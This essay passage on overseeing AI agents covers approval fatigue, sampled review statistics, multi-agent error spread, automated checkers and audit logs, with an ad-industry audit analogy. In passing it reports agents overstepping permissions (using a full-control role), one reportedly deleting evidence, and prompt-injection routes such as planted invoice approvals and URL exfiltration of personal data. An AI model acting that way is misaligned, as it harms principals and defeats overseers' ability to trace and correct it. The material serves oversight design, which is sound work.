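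The paying agent shouldn't have to settle the question by interpreting a sentence. The bank can instead require a signed statement like the one described earlier for the flight booking. A signed statement doesn't help with a vague instruction such as "the owner wants this done quickly", which the model still has to weigh.

### Why people approve almost everything

Asking a person before every action can avoid the problem of authority only if the person reads the question. As noted above, users approved 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* gives an earlier figure of 93%.

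Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention after clicking "approve" too often. The kinder explanation is that users have learned from experience that nearly all the commands are harmless.

The approval rate can't show which explanation is right. Suppose a user is asked to approve 1,000 commands, and 10 are dangerous. A careful user rejects those 10, plus 20 harmless commands that aren't what the user wanted. A careless user rejects 30 at random. Both approve 97%, but the careless user will probably stop none of the dangerous commands.

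Users rejected 39% of plans, which suggests that they push back when a question seems worth reading. But they often reject a plan just because they want a different one, so we can't conclude from this rate that people are good at spotting danger.

Anthropic's study of real sessions, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), found a pattern consistent with justified trust. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any approvals about 20% of the time, compared with more than 40% for people with around 750 sessions. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns versus 5% for beginners. They seem to have moved from approving each step to stepping in when something looked wrong.

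There are other explanations. Approval of every action was the default at the time, so some of the increase may come from people finding a setting they had always wanted, a possibility raised in the study. People who distrusted the agent may have stopped using it long before their 750th session. Users who no longer get approval prompts can't reject them, so some interruptions may replace rejections. Now that automated review is the default for many users, the setting is a poor measure of trust.

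The best evidence for inattention is an experiment Anthropic commissioned. A research company paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work with an agent. Partway through each session, the company replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never actually ran. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) rejected it. Users normally reject 3% of prompts, so the testers weren't clicking completely at random. They rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Some of that drop could be because testers who click quickly get through more prompts.

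The testers worked in an artificial environment and had no files of their own to lose. They knew someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Developers might pay more attention in their own projects, or less after months of routine. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it published the figures to explain why it was making automated review the default.

Researchers could help separate inattention from trust by planting the same kind of command in developers' everyday work, with their consent and without running it. If experienced users rejected most of the planted commands while approving nearly everything else, their trust would be justified. Following the same people over time would account for users who drop out. It would also help to measure how long people look at each prompt and how often they later reverse an approval.

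### What a random sample can show

A provider can also have people review a sample of requests afterwards. Suppose a service handles 10 million requests a day and each reviewer can check 400. A team of 25 checks 10,000, or 0.1%. Checking everything would take 25,000 reviewers.

A team that checks n randomly chosen requests and finds no fault can be about 95% confident that the fault rate is below 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It holds because, if a share p of all requests is faulty, the chance that n randomly chosen requests contain no fault is (1 − p)ⁿ, which drops to 5% when p is about 3/n. For 10,000 requests the limit is 0.03%, which still allows up to 3,000 faulty requests a day in a service that handles 10 million.

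The rule assumes that reviewers recognise every fault they see. If they caught only 13.6% of faults, like the testers, the limit would rise to about 0.22%, or 22,000 requests a day. Trained reviewers should do better, but one who does 400 reviews in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each. At the average growth rate used earlier, the last request of the Astropy repair would contain about 55,800 tokens, which would take nearly three hours to read. A reviewer who reads only the newest reply can check whether it makes sense, but not whether it depends on a mistake made twenty steps earlier.

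A small sample can also miss rare faults for a long time. If ten requests a day leak a customer's password, a 0.1% sample has about a 1% chance each day of including any of them. On average, the first one would reach a reviewer after about 100 days, when the service would have leaked about 1,000 passwords.

Faults also cluster. If one customer's agent breaks and all 500 of its requests that day are wrong, there is a 61% chance that the sample contains none of them. The service's overall fault rate would still be excellent despite that customer's failures.

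Clusters can also make test results look stronger than they are. Anthropic commissioned a test of 72 scenarios in which a web page or other source contained content meant to trick Claude Code into doing something harmful. The testers ran each scenario ten times, and with automated review switched on, none of the 720 attempts succeeded. If the attempts were independent, the rule of three would put the true success rate below 0.42%. But ten runs of one scenario are likely to end the same way. If they always did, the test would amount to 72 attempts and the limit would be 4.2%. Both limits apply only to attacks like the ones in the test.

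Reviewing a sample of requests doesn't catch deliberately hidden faults, because the reviewer sees the request and finds nothing wrong with it. The 2025 Model Spec gives an example in which a website offers to check whether someone qualifies for a tax credit if the agent puts the person's income and social security number into the web address. In a log, that can look like an ordinary page visit, so reviewers who checked more requests would just approve more of these.

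Reviewers are more likely to catch serious faults if they choose where to look. Suppose 20,000 of the day's requests lead to payments, deletions or messages to outsiders, and the team uses 5,000 of its 10,000 reviews on those, so that it sees one in four of them. If all ten daily faults fall into this group, the chance of seeing at least one rises from 1% to 94%. The other 5,000 reviews should stay random, because otherwise nobody would discover a serious fault in a kind of request that had seemed harmless.

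### How errors pass from agent to agent

An agent builds on its own mistakes, whereas a mistake in a chat usually stays in one answer. If each of 31 steps has a 1% chance of adding an error that nobody corrects, about 27% of runs will end with at least one such error. Agents find some of their own mistakes, for instance when a test fails, so the question is whether adding more agents leads to more corrections or more errors.

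*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, by Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), tested this in 180 combinations of models, tasks and ways of organising agents. The models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and the tasks covered financial analysis, web research, planning in a Minecraft-like game and office work. The team compared a single agent with four kinds of group, keeping the tools and token budgets the same so that groups couldn't do better just by using more tokens.

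| Organisation | How it works | Errors relative to a single agent |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | Agents work separately, and the system combines their answers | 17.2 times |
| Decentralised | Agents discuss the task with one another | 7.8 times |
| Hybrid | A coordinator directs agents that can also talk to one another | 5.1 times |
| Centralised | A coordinator hands out the work and checks what comes back | 4.4 times |

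These factors can't mean that 17 times as many tasks failed, because if a single agent fails at half of its tasks, another system can fail at no more than twice as many of them. The independent agents never talked to one another, so their high factor shows what happens when nobody checks the parts before combining them, not how errors spread through conversation.

The effect on finished tasks varied. A coordinator improved results by 80.9% on financial analysis, where agents could work on separate parts at the same time. On the planning task, where each step depends on the last, every kind of group did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent. Groups also tended to stop helping once a single agent could solve about 45% of the tasks. Models have improved a lot since then, so the exact figures are probably out of date. A company can run the comparison on its own work before assuming that a second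 agent will act as a check.

A checking agent can fail by checking the wrong thing. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, by Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), describes a group of agents that wrote a chess program. The program passed superficial checks, such as whether the code compiled, but still contained bugs because no agent had tested it against the rules of chess.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, by Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), lists seven factors that make groups of agents risky. Several of them describe the landlord's two agents:

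- **Information asymmetries:** the paying agent can't see what the owner actually told the repairs agent.
- **Network effects:** a false invoice that one agent accepts can reach every agent that relies on its records.
- **Commitment and trust:** neither agent can easily prove to the other that it will keep to an agreement.
- **Multi-agent security:** an attacker can take over the least protected agent and use it to instruct the others, or split a harmful job into parts that each look harmless.
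- **Selection pressures:** businesses may keep the agents that finish quickly and ask few questions, and drop the cautious ones.

The other two are destabilising dynamics, such as the bidding cycles in the previous section, and emergent agency, where a group shows goals or abilities that none of its members has alone. Emergent agency is the most speculative of the seven. A supervisor has more reason to start with network effects and security, because a single bad message can cause trouble and a company can test for this by planting a false message.

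### Choosing who or what does the checking

The case for automated review is strong if the alternative is a person clicking through hundreds of prompts. In Anthropic's experiment, the automated check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, while the testers blocked 13.6%, and the check's performance didn't fall as sessions got longer. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked the check with invented cases, and improvements made in response cut the share it missed from 12% to 7%.

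Results from real use support the same conclusion, but less strongly. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with automated review. However, users chose their own settings, and some may have picked manual approval because the work was risky. A model also did the grading, and it may miss the same kinds of harmful actions that the automated review misses.

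The main argument against relying on machine review is that the checker may share the agent's blind spots. Suppose an agent makes a harmful mistake in 5% of its tasks and a checker misses 10% of those mistakes. If the two fail independently, 0.5% of tasks end in an unnoticed mistake. If the checker shares the misconception behind half of the mistakes, and so misses all of those, the figure is 2.75%. Adding a second checker of the same kind would reduce the rate from 0.5% to 0.05% in the first case, but only from 2.75% to about 2.5% in the second.

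Models share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared more than 350 models and found that on one set of questions, when two models both answered wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Each question had four options, so two models picking at random among the three wrong ones would match a third of the time. The more accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies, so using another company's model to check the output helps less than it would if their errors were independent.

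People and machines can miss the same things too. The published totals from the experiment with the planted commands are enough to work out the overlap:

| | Automated check blocked it | Automated check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Testers rejected 14.6% of the commands that the automated check blocked but only 5.2% of those it allowed, probably because the allowed ones were less obvious. If these testers had reviewed everything the check allowed, the share caught would have risen only from 89.0% to 89.6%. A tired person therefore adds little as a backup to an automated check, and a second check needs either different evidence or a reviewer with far more time.

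Checkers can often use different evidence. One can compare the proposed action with the principal's original instruction without reading the agent's explanation, which might mislead it. Ordinary software can check whether an invoice matches an order. The operator can also plant known faults every week, as with the fake ad requests, and measure how many the whole system misses instead of testing each checker alone.

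People are more useful when they are asked fewer and better questions. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* quotes an engineer, Kai, who uses automated review for all of his own coding, often in three or four sessions at once. When an agent reviews a colleague's code on his behalf, he checks the agent's work himself. Anthropic still recommends personal review for high-stakes changes to systems that customers depend on.

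Anyone who adopts such a rule has to define "consequential". Payments, deletions, messages to outsiders and new permissions are a sensible start. Thresholds have to apply to totals, because an agent that needs approval above $100 can make ten payments of $90 without approval, even if it isn't trying to evade the limit. The system that sorts the actions can also make mistakes, so reviewers should check a sample of those it labels routine.

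Limits on an agent's permissions can stop a bad action even when no one notices it. Anthropic describes a case where someone at the company asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and Claude tried to use a role with full control over the account. An automated check caught this. If the agent had never had permission to grant that role, the attempt would have failed even if the check had missed it. But someone has to configure permissions for each new capability, and people who find the limits annoying tend to remove them. By June 2026, nearly half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without asking. Most of those rules were broad enough to allow almost anything.

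A named person should be responsible for each agent, so that someone receives its alerts and answers for its limits. That person also needs the power to stop the agent, enough working hours to review what it does, and the freedom to do either without first proving that something is wrong. If the landlord names an office manager who can't switch off the paying agent and has no time to read its messages, the manager will be blamed for the next wrong payment, but the agent will be no safer. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they had little control over, much as the front of a car absorbs a crash.

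## Keeping records that let an outsider reconstruct what happened

Suppose the landlord's paying agent sends the $4,000 for the boiler, and the owner says nobody approved it. The false approval could have started with the repairs agent or with a sentence in the contractor's invoice. The landlord's insurer has to find out which from records held by several companies. British advertisers faced a similar problem when they asked in January 2018 where their money had gone, and the answer they published in May 2020 was incomplete.

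### The audit of 2020

ISBA, the trade body for British advertisers, hired the accounting firm PwC to trace its members' spending through the chain of buying and selling platforms. The resulting *Programmatic Supply Chain Transparency Study* (2020) covers 15 advertisers, such as Tesco and Unilever, and 12 publishers, such as The Guardian. These companies were keen to share their data, but PwC still took more than a year to get the data it needed.

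The 15 advertisers used nearly 300 different chains of companies to reach the 12 publishers. PwC counted 267 million impressions that the advertisers had bought from the publishers. It could match the companies' records for only 31 million of them, or 12%.

Permissions caused much of the delay. Companies weren't sure who had to agree to what, and PwC had to ask as many as four of them to approve the release of one set of data about one part of one chain. Some companies kept only totals, which can't be broken back down into individual impressions. Others kept their records for different lengths of time, or recorded details of an impression that the next company in the chain did not, so PwC had no common field to match on. ISBA's *UK programmatic audit suggests improvements in online advertising transparency* adds that some data holders refused to release their data.

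The formats were also inconsistent. One record gave the time as 1581900137000, the number of milliseconds since the start of 1970 (17 February 2020). Another gave a date as 11.01.20, which could mean 11 January or 1 November. Amounts of money appeared in formats ranging from £0.01 to a dollar figure with 19 decimal places. A programmer can convert all of these, but only after finding out what each company meant.

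For the impressions that PwC did match, the average £100 of advertisers' spending went to:

| Recipient | Amount |
|---|---|
| Publishers | £51 |
| Agencies | £7 |
| Buying platforms | £8 |
| Other technology on the buyer's side | £10 |
| Selling platforms | £8 |
| Other technology on the seller's side | £1 |
| Unattributed | £15 |

The last row, which became famous as the "unknown delta", is the average gap between the winning bid in the buying platform's records and the revenue in the selling platform's records for the same impression. People often misunderstand this figure, which has nothing to do with the 88% of impressions that PwC couldn't match. Digital Content Next's *New ISBA research challenges the programmatic supply chain* (2020) confuses the two problems by describing the £15 as bids with no matching revenue.

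ISBA lists several possible causes for the £15, including currency conversion, fees that don't appear in the data, resale between platforms, discounts applied after the auction and PwC's estimates where data was missing. Some of these are harmless, and an undisclosed fee could break a contract without being a crime, so the £15 isn't proof of theft. The gap ranged from nothing to 86% of spending depending on the chain, so there may well be several explanations. Sam Tomlinson, who led the work at PwC, argues in PwC's *Where does your online advertising spend really go?* that the press picked the wrong headline and should have focused on how hard it was to get usable data.

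### Better matching, on a small part of the market

The second study, published in January 2023, covered 11 advertisers and 10 publishers. PwC matched 58% of impressions and left only 3% of spending unattributed. In *Programmatic Advertising’s “Unknown Delta” Drops to Three Percent in Second ISBA/PwC Study*, Cross-Kovoor (2023) credits much of the improvement to the buying and selling platforms, which now all supplied log-level data instead of totals. The audit took nine months, half as long as the first, though PwC thinks five should be enough.

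Publishers' share of spending rose to 65%, 14 points above the 51% in the first study, but part of that increase came from a change in PwC's method. By the new method, publishers had received 57% in 2020 and 17% of spending had been unattributed, according to *'Unknown delta'* (Birmingham, 2023).

The ad fraud researcher Augustine Fou objected that PwC had traced only 61 million of the 1.3 billion impressions in the study, which is less than 5%. Both percentages can be right if the 58% refers to about 105 million impressions. The other 1.2 billion were probably outside the test, because most of the advertisers' ads ran on sites whose owners weren't taking part. In the first study, only 19% of impressions went to participating publishers. Fou's figure is therefore weak evidence of how often matching fails when someone tries it. It does show that the audit covered little of the advertisers'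 spending, and an advertiser presumably wants to know about all of it.

The companies in the study weren't typical either. The Drum (2023) points out that less scrupulous vendors are unlikely to volunteer for an audit. ISBA told Birmingham that the result had depended on "excessive support" from PwC's specialists and that it didn't expect the rest of the market to do as well.

PwC tried and failed to match the other 42% of impressions. Tomlinson saw "no immediate cause for concern", according to The Media Leader's *ISBA/PwC*, because he expected them to look much like the matched ones. If he was wrong, the unattributed share of spending could be much higher than 3%. Assuming that all impressions cost the same, it could be anywhere from 1.7%, if all the spending on unmatched impressions could be attributed, to 43.7%, if none could. The same calculation for 2020 gives a range of 1.8% to 89.8%.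 The extremes are implausible, but the range is much narrower than in 2020 because PwC matched more impressions, which is why the higher match rate was arguably the more important improvement.

### When companies hand over their logs

The ANA, the American advertisers' association, ran its own audit of $123 million spent between September 2022 and January 2023. Its best-known result, that only 36 cents of each dollar "effectively reaches the consumer", measures something different from ISBA's 65%. The ANA's *Programmatic Media Supply Chain Transparency Study* (2023) found that fees took 29 cents, so publishers received roughly 71. The association then subtracted 35 cents for impressions that weren't useful as its later benchmark defines the term.

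The match rate exceeded 99% wherever companies supplied their logs, but the logs were hard to get. Of the 67 advertisers that wanted to take part, 46 dropped out because of legal and other obstacles to obtaining their own data. The team asked 19 technology companies for logs and received them from 12.

Some advertisers now match logs continuously instead of every few years. MediaVillage's *The Power of Log-Level Data* describes TAG TrustNet, the service behind the ANA study, which collects logs from each company in the chain and joins them impression by impression. The ANA's quarterly benchmark grew out of this work. By 2024 most suppliers offered access to their logs, including Yahoo and TripleLift, which hadn't supplied any for the 2023 study. HispanicAd's *2024 Programmatic Benchmark Study* reports that some limits remained.

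Advertisers have been slow to use the data. In the ANA's 2023 survey, 41% said their company analysed log-level data and 30% didn't know. One consumer goods company that analysed its data cut its cost per useful impression by 28% in five months. This figure comes from a success story by the people who run the matching service and has no comparison group, so prices may also have fallen for other reasons.

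Ruben Schreurs, a media consultant, thinks most of this is overkill. In Digiday's *‘Unknown delta’*, he said that matching logs in real time was like buying a supercomputer "to calculate 1+1", and that advertisers should periodically compare their total spending with what their main publishers received. He is probably right if the goal is to find out how much money goes missing. Comparing totals takes little work, and a buyer of AI services should do it with its invoices every month. But it wouldn't help the landlord's insurer, which needs to explain one particular payment.

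### How broken links add up

A match rate for a whole chain doesn't show how often each join between records succeeds. If an impression leaves records with four companies, an auditor has to make three joins to trace it. If each join succeeds independently with probability p, the auditor can trace p³ of all impressions. A match rate of 12% then means that about 49% of joins succeed, and a rate of 58% means about 83%.

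Chains of AI services can be longer. Connecting the records of an agent's purchase can take six joins, because they may be spread across the principal's app, the agent platform, a router, a cloud company, the model's maker, a tool server and a bank.

| Success rate per join | Traceable with three joins | Traceable with six joins |
|---|---|---|
| 49% | 12% | 1% |
| 83% | 58% | 34% |
| 99% | 97% | 94% |
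| 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.4% |

At the second study's rate, an investigator could trace a six-join purchase only about a third of the time.

This is a rough model, and its assumptions err in both directions. Cross-Kovoor describes the ISBA match as being only between buying and selling platforms. If that was a single join with a 58% success rate, six such joins would leave 4% of purchases traceable. But failures tend to cluster, because a company that keeps no logs breaks every chain it belongs to. If the same 17% of purchases failed at every join, the other 83% would stay traceable however long the chain was.

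Agents also require more reliable records because one job involves many requests. An advertising auditor can learn a lot from a good sample of impressions, but someone investigating one agent needs that agent's records. If each of the 31 requests in the Astropy repair needed three joins and 99% of joins succeeded, there would be only a 39% chance of reconstructing the whole run. If 99.9% succeeded, the chance would be 91%. A missing request may not matter, but nobody can know that without seeing it.

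### What an agent's record should contain

No single company can fill in all of the fields that an investigator needs.

| Field | What it should show | Who can record it |
|---|---|---|
| Request identifier | Which records describe the same request, and which earlier message or request led to it | The agent's harness creates it, and every other company copies it |
| Caller | The account, and which running copy of the agent sent the request | The harness and the model provider |
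| Principal | Whom the agent was acting for, and the permission it relied on | The company that runs the agent |
| Model version | The exact version and settings, since a product name can cover several | The model provider |
| Tool calls | What the agent told each tool to do, and what the tool returned | The harness and the tool server |
| Cost | Tokens of each type, the price and any mark-up | Every company that charges |
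| Outcome | Whether the action took effect, and whether anyone reversed it later | The bank, shop or other system that carried it out |

The identifier is the most important field because it connects the others. In the boiler case, the landlord's software gives the invoice a number when it arrives. The repairs agent's request gets its own number and lists the invoice as its source. The message to the paying agent lists that request, and the payment lists that message. The insurer can then trace the payment back to the contractor's sentence.

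If one company in the middle drops the identifier, the insurer has to match the records by time and amount, which may work for one $4,000 boiler but won't work for thousands of similar requests that arrive in the same minute. A router that needs its own identifiers should therefore store the original next to its own. Retries should keep the request's identifier and add an attempt number, so that 27 calls caused by one failing request don't look like 27 separate decisions.

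Some people in the ad industry have asked for a shared transaction identifier of this kind for years. Birmingham reports that large companies were said to be resisting it in Australia, where the trade body IAB Australia also worried about privacy. AI services have fewer entrenched formats to replace, so they should find it easier to agree on a shared identifier now.

The harness can keep storage manageable by saving only what each step adds, instead of every prompt in full. For the Astropy repair, this would take about a sixteenth of the space. The harness then also has to record each time it shortens or edits the conversation, or nobody will be able to rebuild what the model actually received.

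### Who keeps the records, and for how long

A chain of records is complete only until one company deletes its part. If the agent platform keeps its logs for a year, the model provider for 90 days and the router for 30, the router's logs will be gone by the time a complaint arrives in week six. The company that runs the agent can avoid this by collecting a receipt from each supplier at the time of the request. If it waits until something has gone wrong, it will be asking suppliers for evidence that might be used against them.

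How long to keep records depends on how late problems are discovered. A customer may notice a wrong hotel booking the same week, while a bug in a payroll program can stay hidden until the end of the tax year. It makes sense to keep the full text for a few months and a summary with the identifiers, model version, cost and outcome for several years. When someone reports a problem, the company has to suspend automatic deletion of all records connected with it.

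An agent shouldn't be able to alter its own log. In the $78,000 Codex case described earlier, the agent reportedly deleted most of the evidence. A separate program can write the log where the agent has no permission to delete it. Each entry can also include a hash of the one before, so that removing or editing an entry leaves hashes that don't match. Whoever controls the log could still recalculate all the hashes, so the company should regularly send the latest one to an outsider, such as its auditor.

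A company can test its records before it needs them. Every few months it can pick 100 past actions at random, give an outsider only the log access a real investigator would have, and count how many the outsider can reconstruct. The test would be more useful if it sampled only payments and deletions, since people are most likely to dispute those.

### Why a complete log may not explain a decision

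Even if the insurer has every record, it can't tell whether the contractor's sentence caused the payment. The records show that the sentence went into the repairs agent's prompt, that the repairs agent passed it on and that the paying agent then paid. But the paying agent might have paid anyway, perhaps because it paid every invoice under $5,000. The ISBA audit had a similar limit, since the £15 gap was in impressions whose records did match.

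The agent's own explanation is weak evidence. In the bidding experiment described earlier, models often wrote down the right numbers and then chose a different bid. Providers also often hide the full reasoning, so the log may hold only a summary.

Running the case again is more informative. The insurer could have the paying agent process the same message 100 times with the claim of approval and 100 times without it, using a fake bank connection so that no money moves. If the agent pays in 96 of the first set and 4 of the second, the claim very probably made the difference. This test requires the exact model version, which the provider may have withdrawn, and the tools' original outputs, because a live search could return something else today. Even a clear result shows only what the agent usually does, and the original run could have been an exception.

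### Privacy, trade secrets and zero-retention contracts

A log detailed enough for an investigator also contains information worth stealing. The landlord's log would contain tenants' names, their complaints and perhaps a photo of someone's bedroom. An agent that manages email would leave a copy of its principal's correspondence in the log. Keeping passwords out of prompts helps, but removing everything sensitive from a conversation would leave no usable record of it.

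Companies also have their own secrets. A business may consider its standing instructions to an agent valuable, and a router may not want customers to know what it pays for tokens. ISBA cited confidentiality when it declined to tell Birmingham how much the unattributed share varied in the second study.

Some AI providers offer business customers zero-retention contracts, under which the provider deletes prompts and replies once it has answered. Hospitals and law firms have good reasons to want this. But in a dispute, the provider can't confirm what its model received or returned, and the customer has the only copy. The other side may suspect the customer of editing it.

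Hashes can reduce the conflict. The customer keeps the text, and the provider signs a hash of the request and the reply before it deletes them. In a dispute, the customer produces the text and anyone can check that it matches the signed hash. Short texts need extra protection, because an attacker could calculate the hash of every possible social security number and look for a match. Adding a long random number to the text before hashing it prevents this, but the customer must then keep that number too. The method doesn't help if the customer has lost the text or doesn't want to produce it.

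Names can stay separate from the log in much the same way. Chan and colleagues compare this to licence plates, which let the police find a car's owner without showing the name to everyone on the road. They suggest a trusted intermediary could hold the identities behind agents and reveal them only to authorised parties. The intermediary would hold a very sensitive list, so this moves the privacy risk to one place without removing it.

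### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act contains the most specific logging rules for AI, but they don't apply yet. They cover "high-risk" systems, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed them:

| Type of system | Logging rules apply from |
|---|---|
| High-risk because of its use, such as screening job applicants | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk because it is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device | 2 August 2028 |

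Systems already in use by those dates are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Most of the agents discussed so far, including coding agents and ad buyers, would not normally count as high-risk.

Once the rules apply, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its life. The official text on the European Commission's *Article 12* page requires logs that help to identify risks and monitor how the system works. For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces on a camera to a database, the logs must include at least the start and end of each use, the database, the input that produced a match and the people who verified it. The text lists no minimum contents for other high-risk systems, so those responsible for them have to decide what is relevant.

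Providers of high-risk systems must keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*. The European Commission's *Article 26* page gives the same minimum for businesses that use these systems. Both duties cover only logs the company controls, and other laws, especially on data protection, can change the period. datenschutz notizen's *AI Logging under the EU AI Act* adds that providers must explain to these businesses how to collect and interpret the logs.

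These articles don't require companies to pass on a shared identifier, so every company in a chain could obey the law and keep six months of flawless logs, yet no investigator could link one company's logs to another's. British advertising was in roughly this position in 2020.

Some duties already apply. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, covers any log containing personal data and requires companies to delete that data when they no longer need it. Tax rules require them to keep invoices, though an invoice for tokens doesn't show what an agent did with them. The July regulation also lets the EU's AI Office order companies under its direct supervision to preserve data it needs to check compliance, and fine them if they don't. For now, an ordinary agent operator in Europe is clearly required by law to delete old personal data but has no comparable duty to keep a usable log.

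### Who pays when records are missing

The loss usually stays with whoever has already paid, because a person who wants money back generally has to prove the claim. A missing record therefore hurts the claimant, even if somebody else deleted it. If the agent platform has deleted the repairs agent's messages, the landlord may be unable to show that the contractor planted the approval, and would then be left with the $4,000 loss.

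Sellers have an incentive not to keep good records, because records help customers win disputes over charges. Suppose customers dispute 2% of a router's charges, and win half of those disputes when there are records but only a tenth when there are none. Keeping good records would then cost the router an extra 0.8% of its revenue in refunds, plus the cost of storage.

A contract can reverse this by listing the fields the seller must record and how long it must keep them, and by cancelling any disputed charge for which the seller can't produce the record within, say, ten days. A general right to audit achieves less, since ISBA found that publishers rarely used theirs. A cancellation clause might cover the few cents charged for the requests that led to the boiler payment, but the $4,000 would need a separate promise of compensation or an insurance policy. Small customers may not have the bargaining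 power to get either.

The law can also shift the burden of proof. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, now counts software as a product and lets a court order a manufacturer to disclose evidence about a product that has injured someone. If the manufacturer doesn't, the court presumes that the product was defective unless the manufacturer proves otherwise. The directive covers products that come onto the market after 9 December 2026. It compensates people for injuries, damaged private property and lost personal data, so the landlord would still have to recover the $4,000 some other way.
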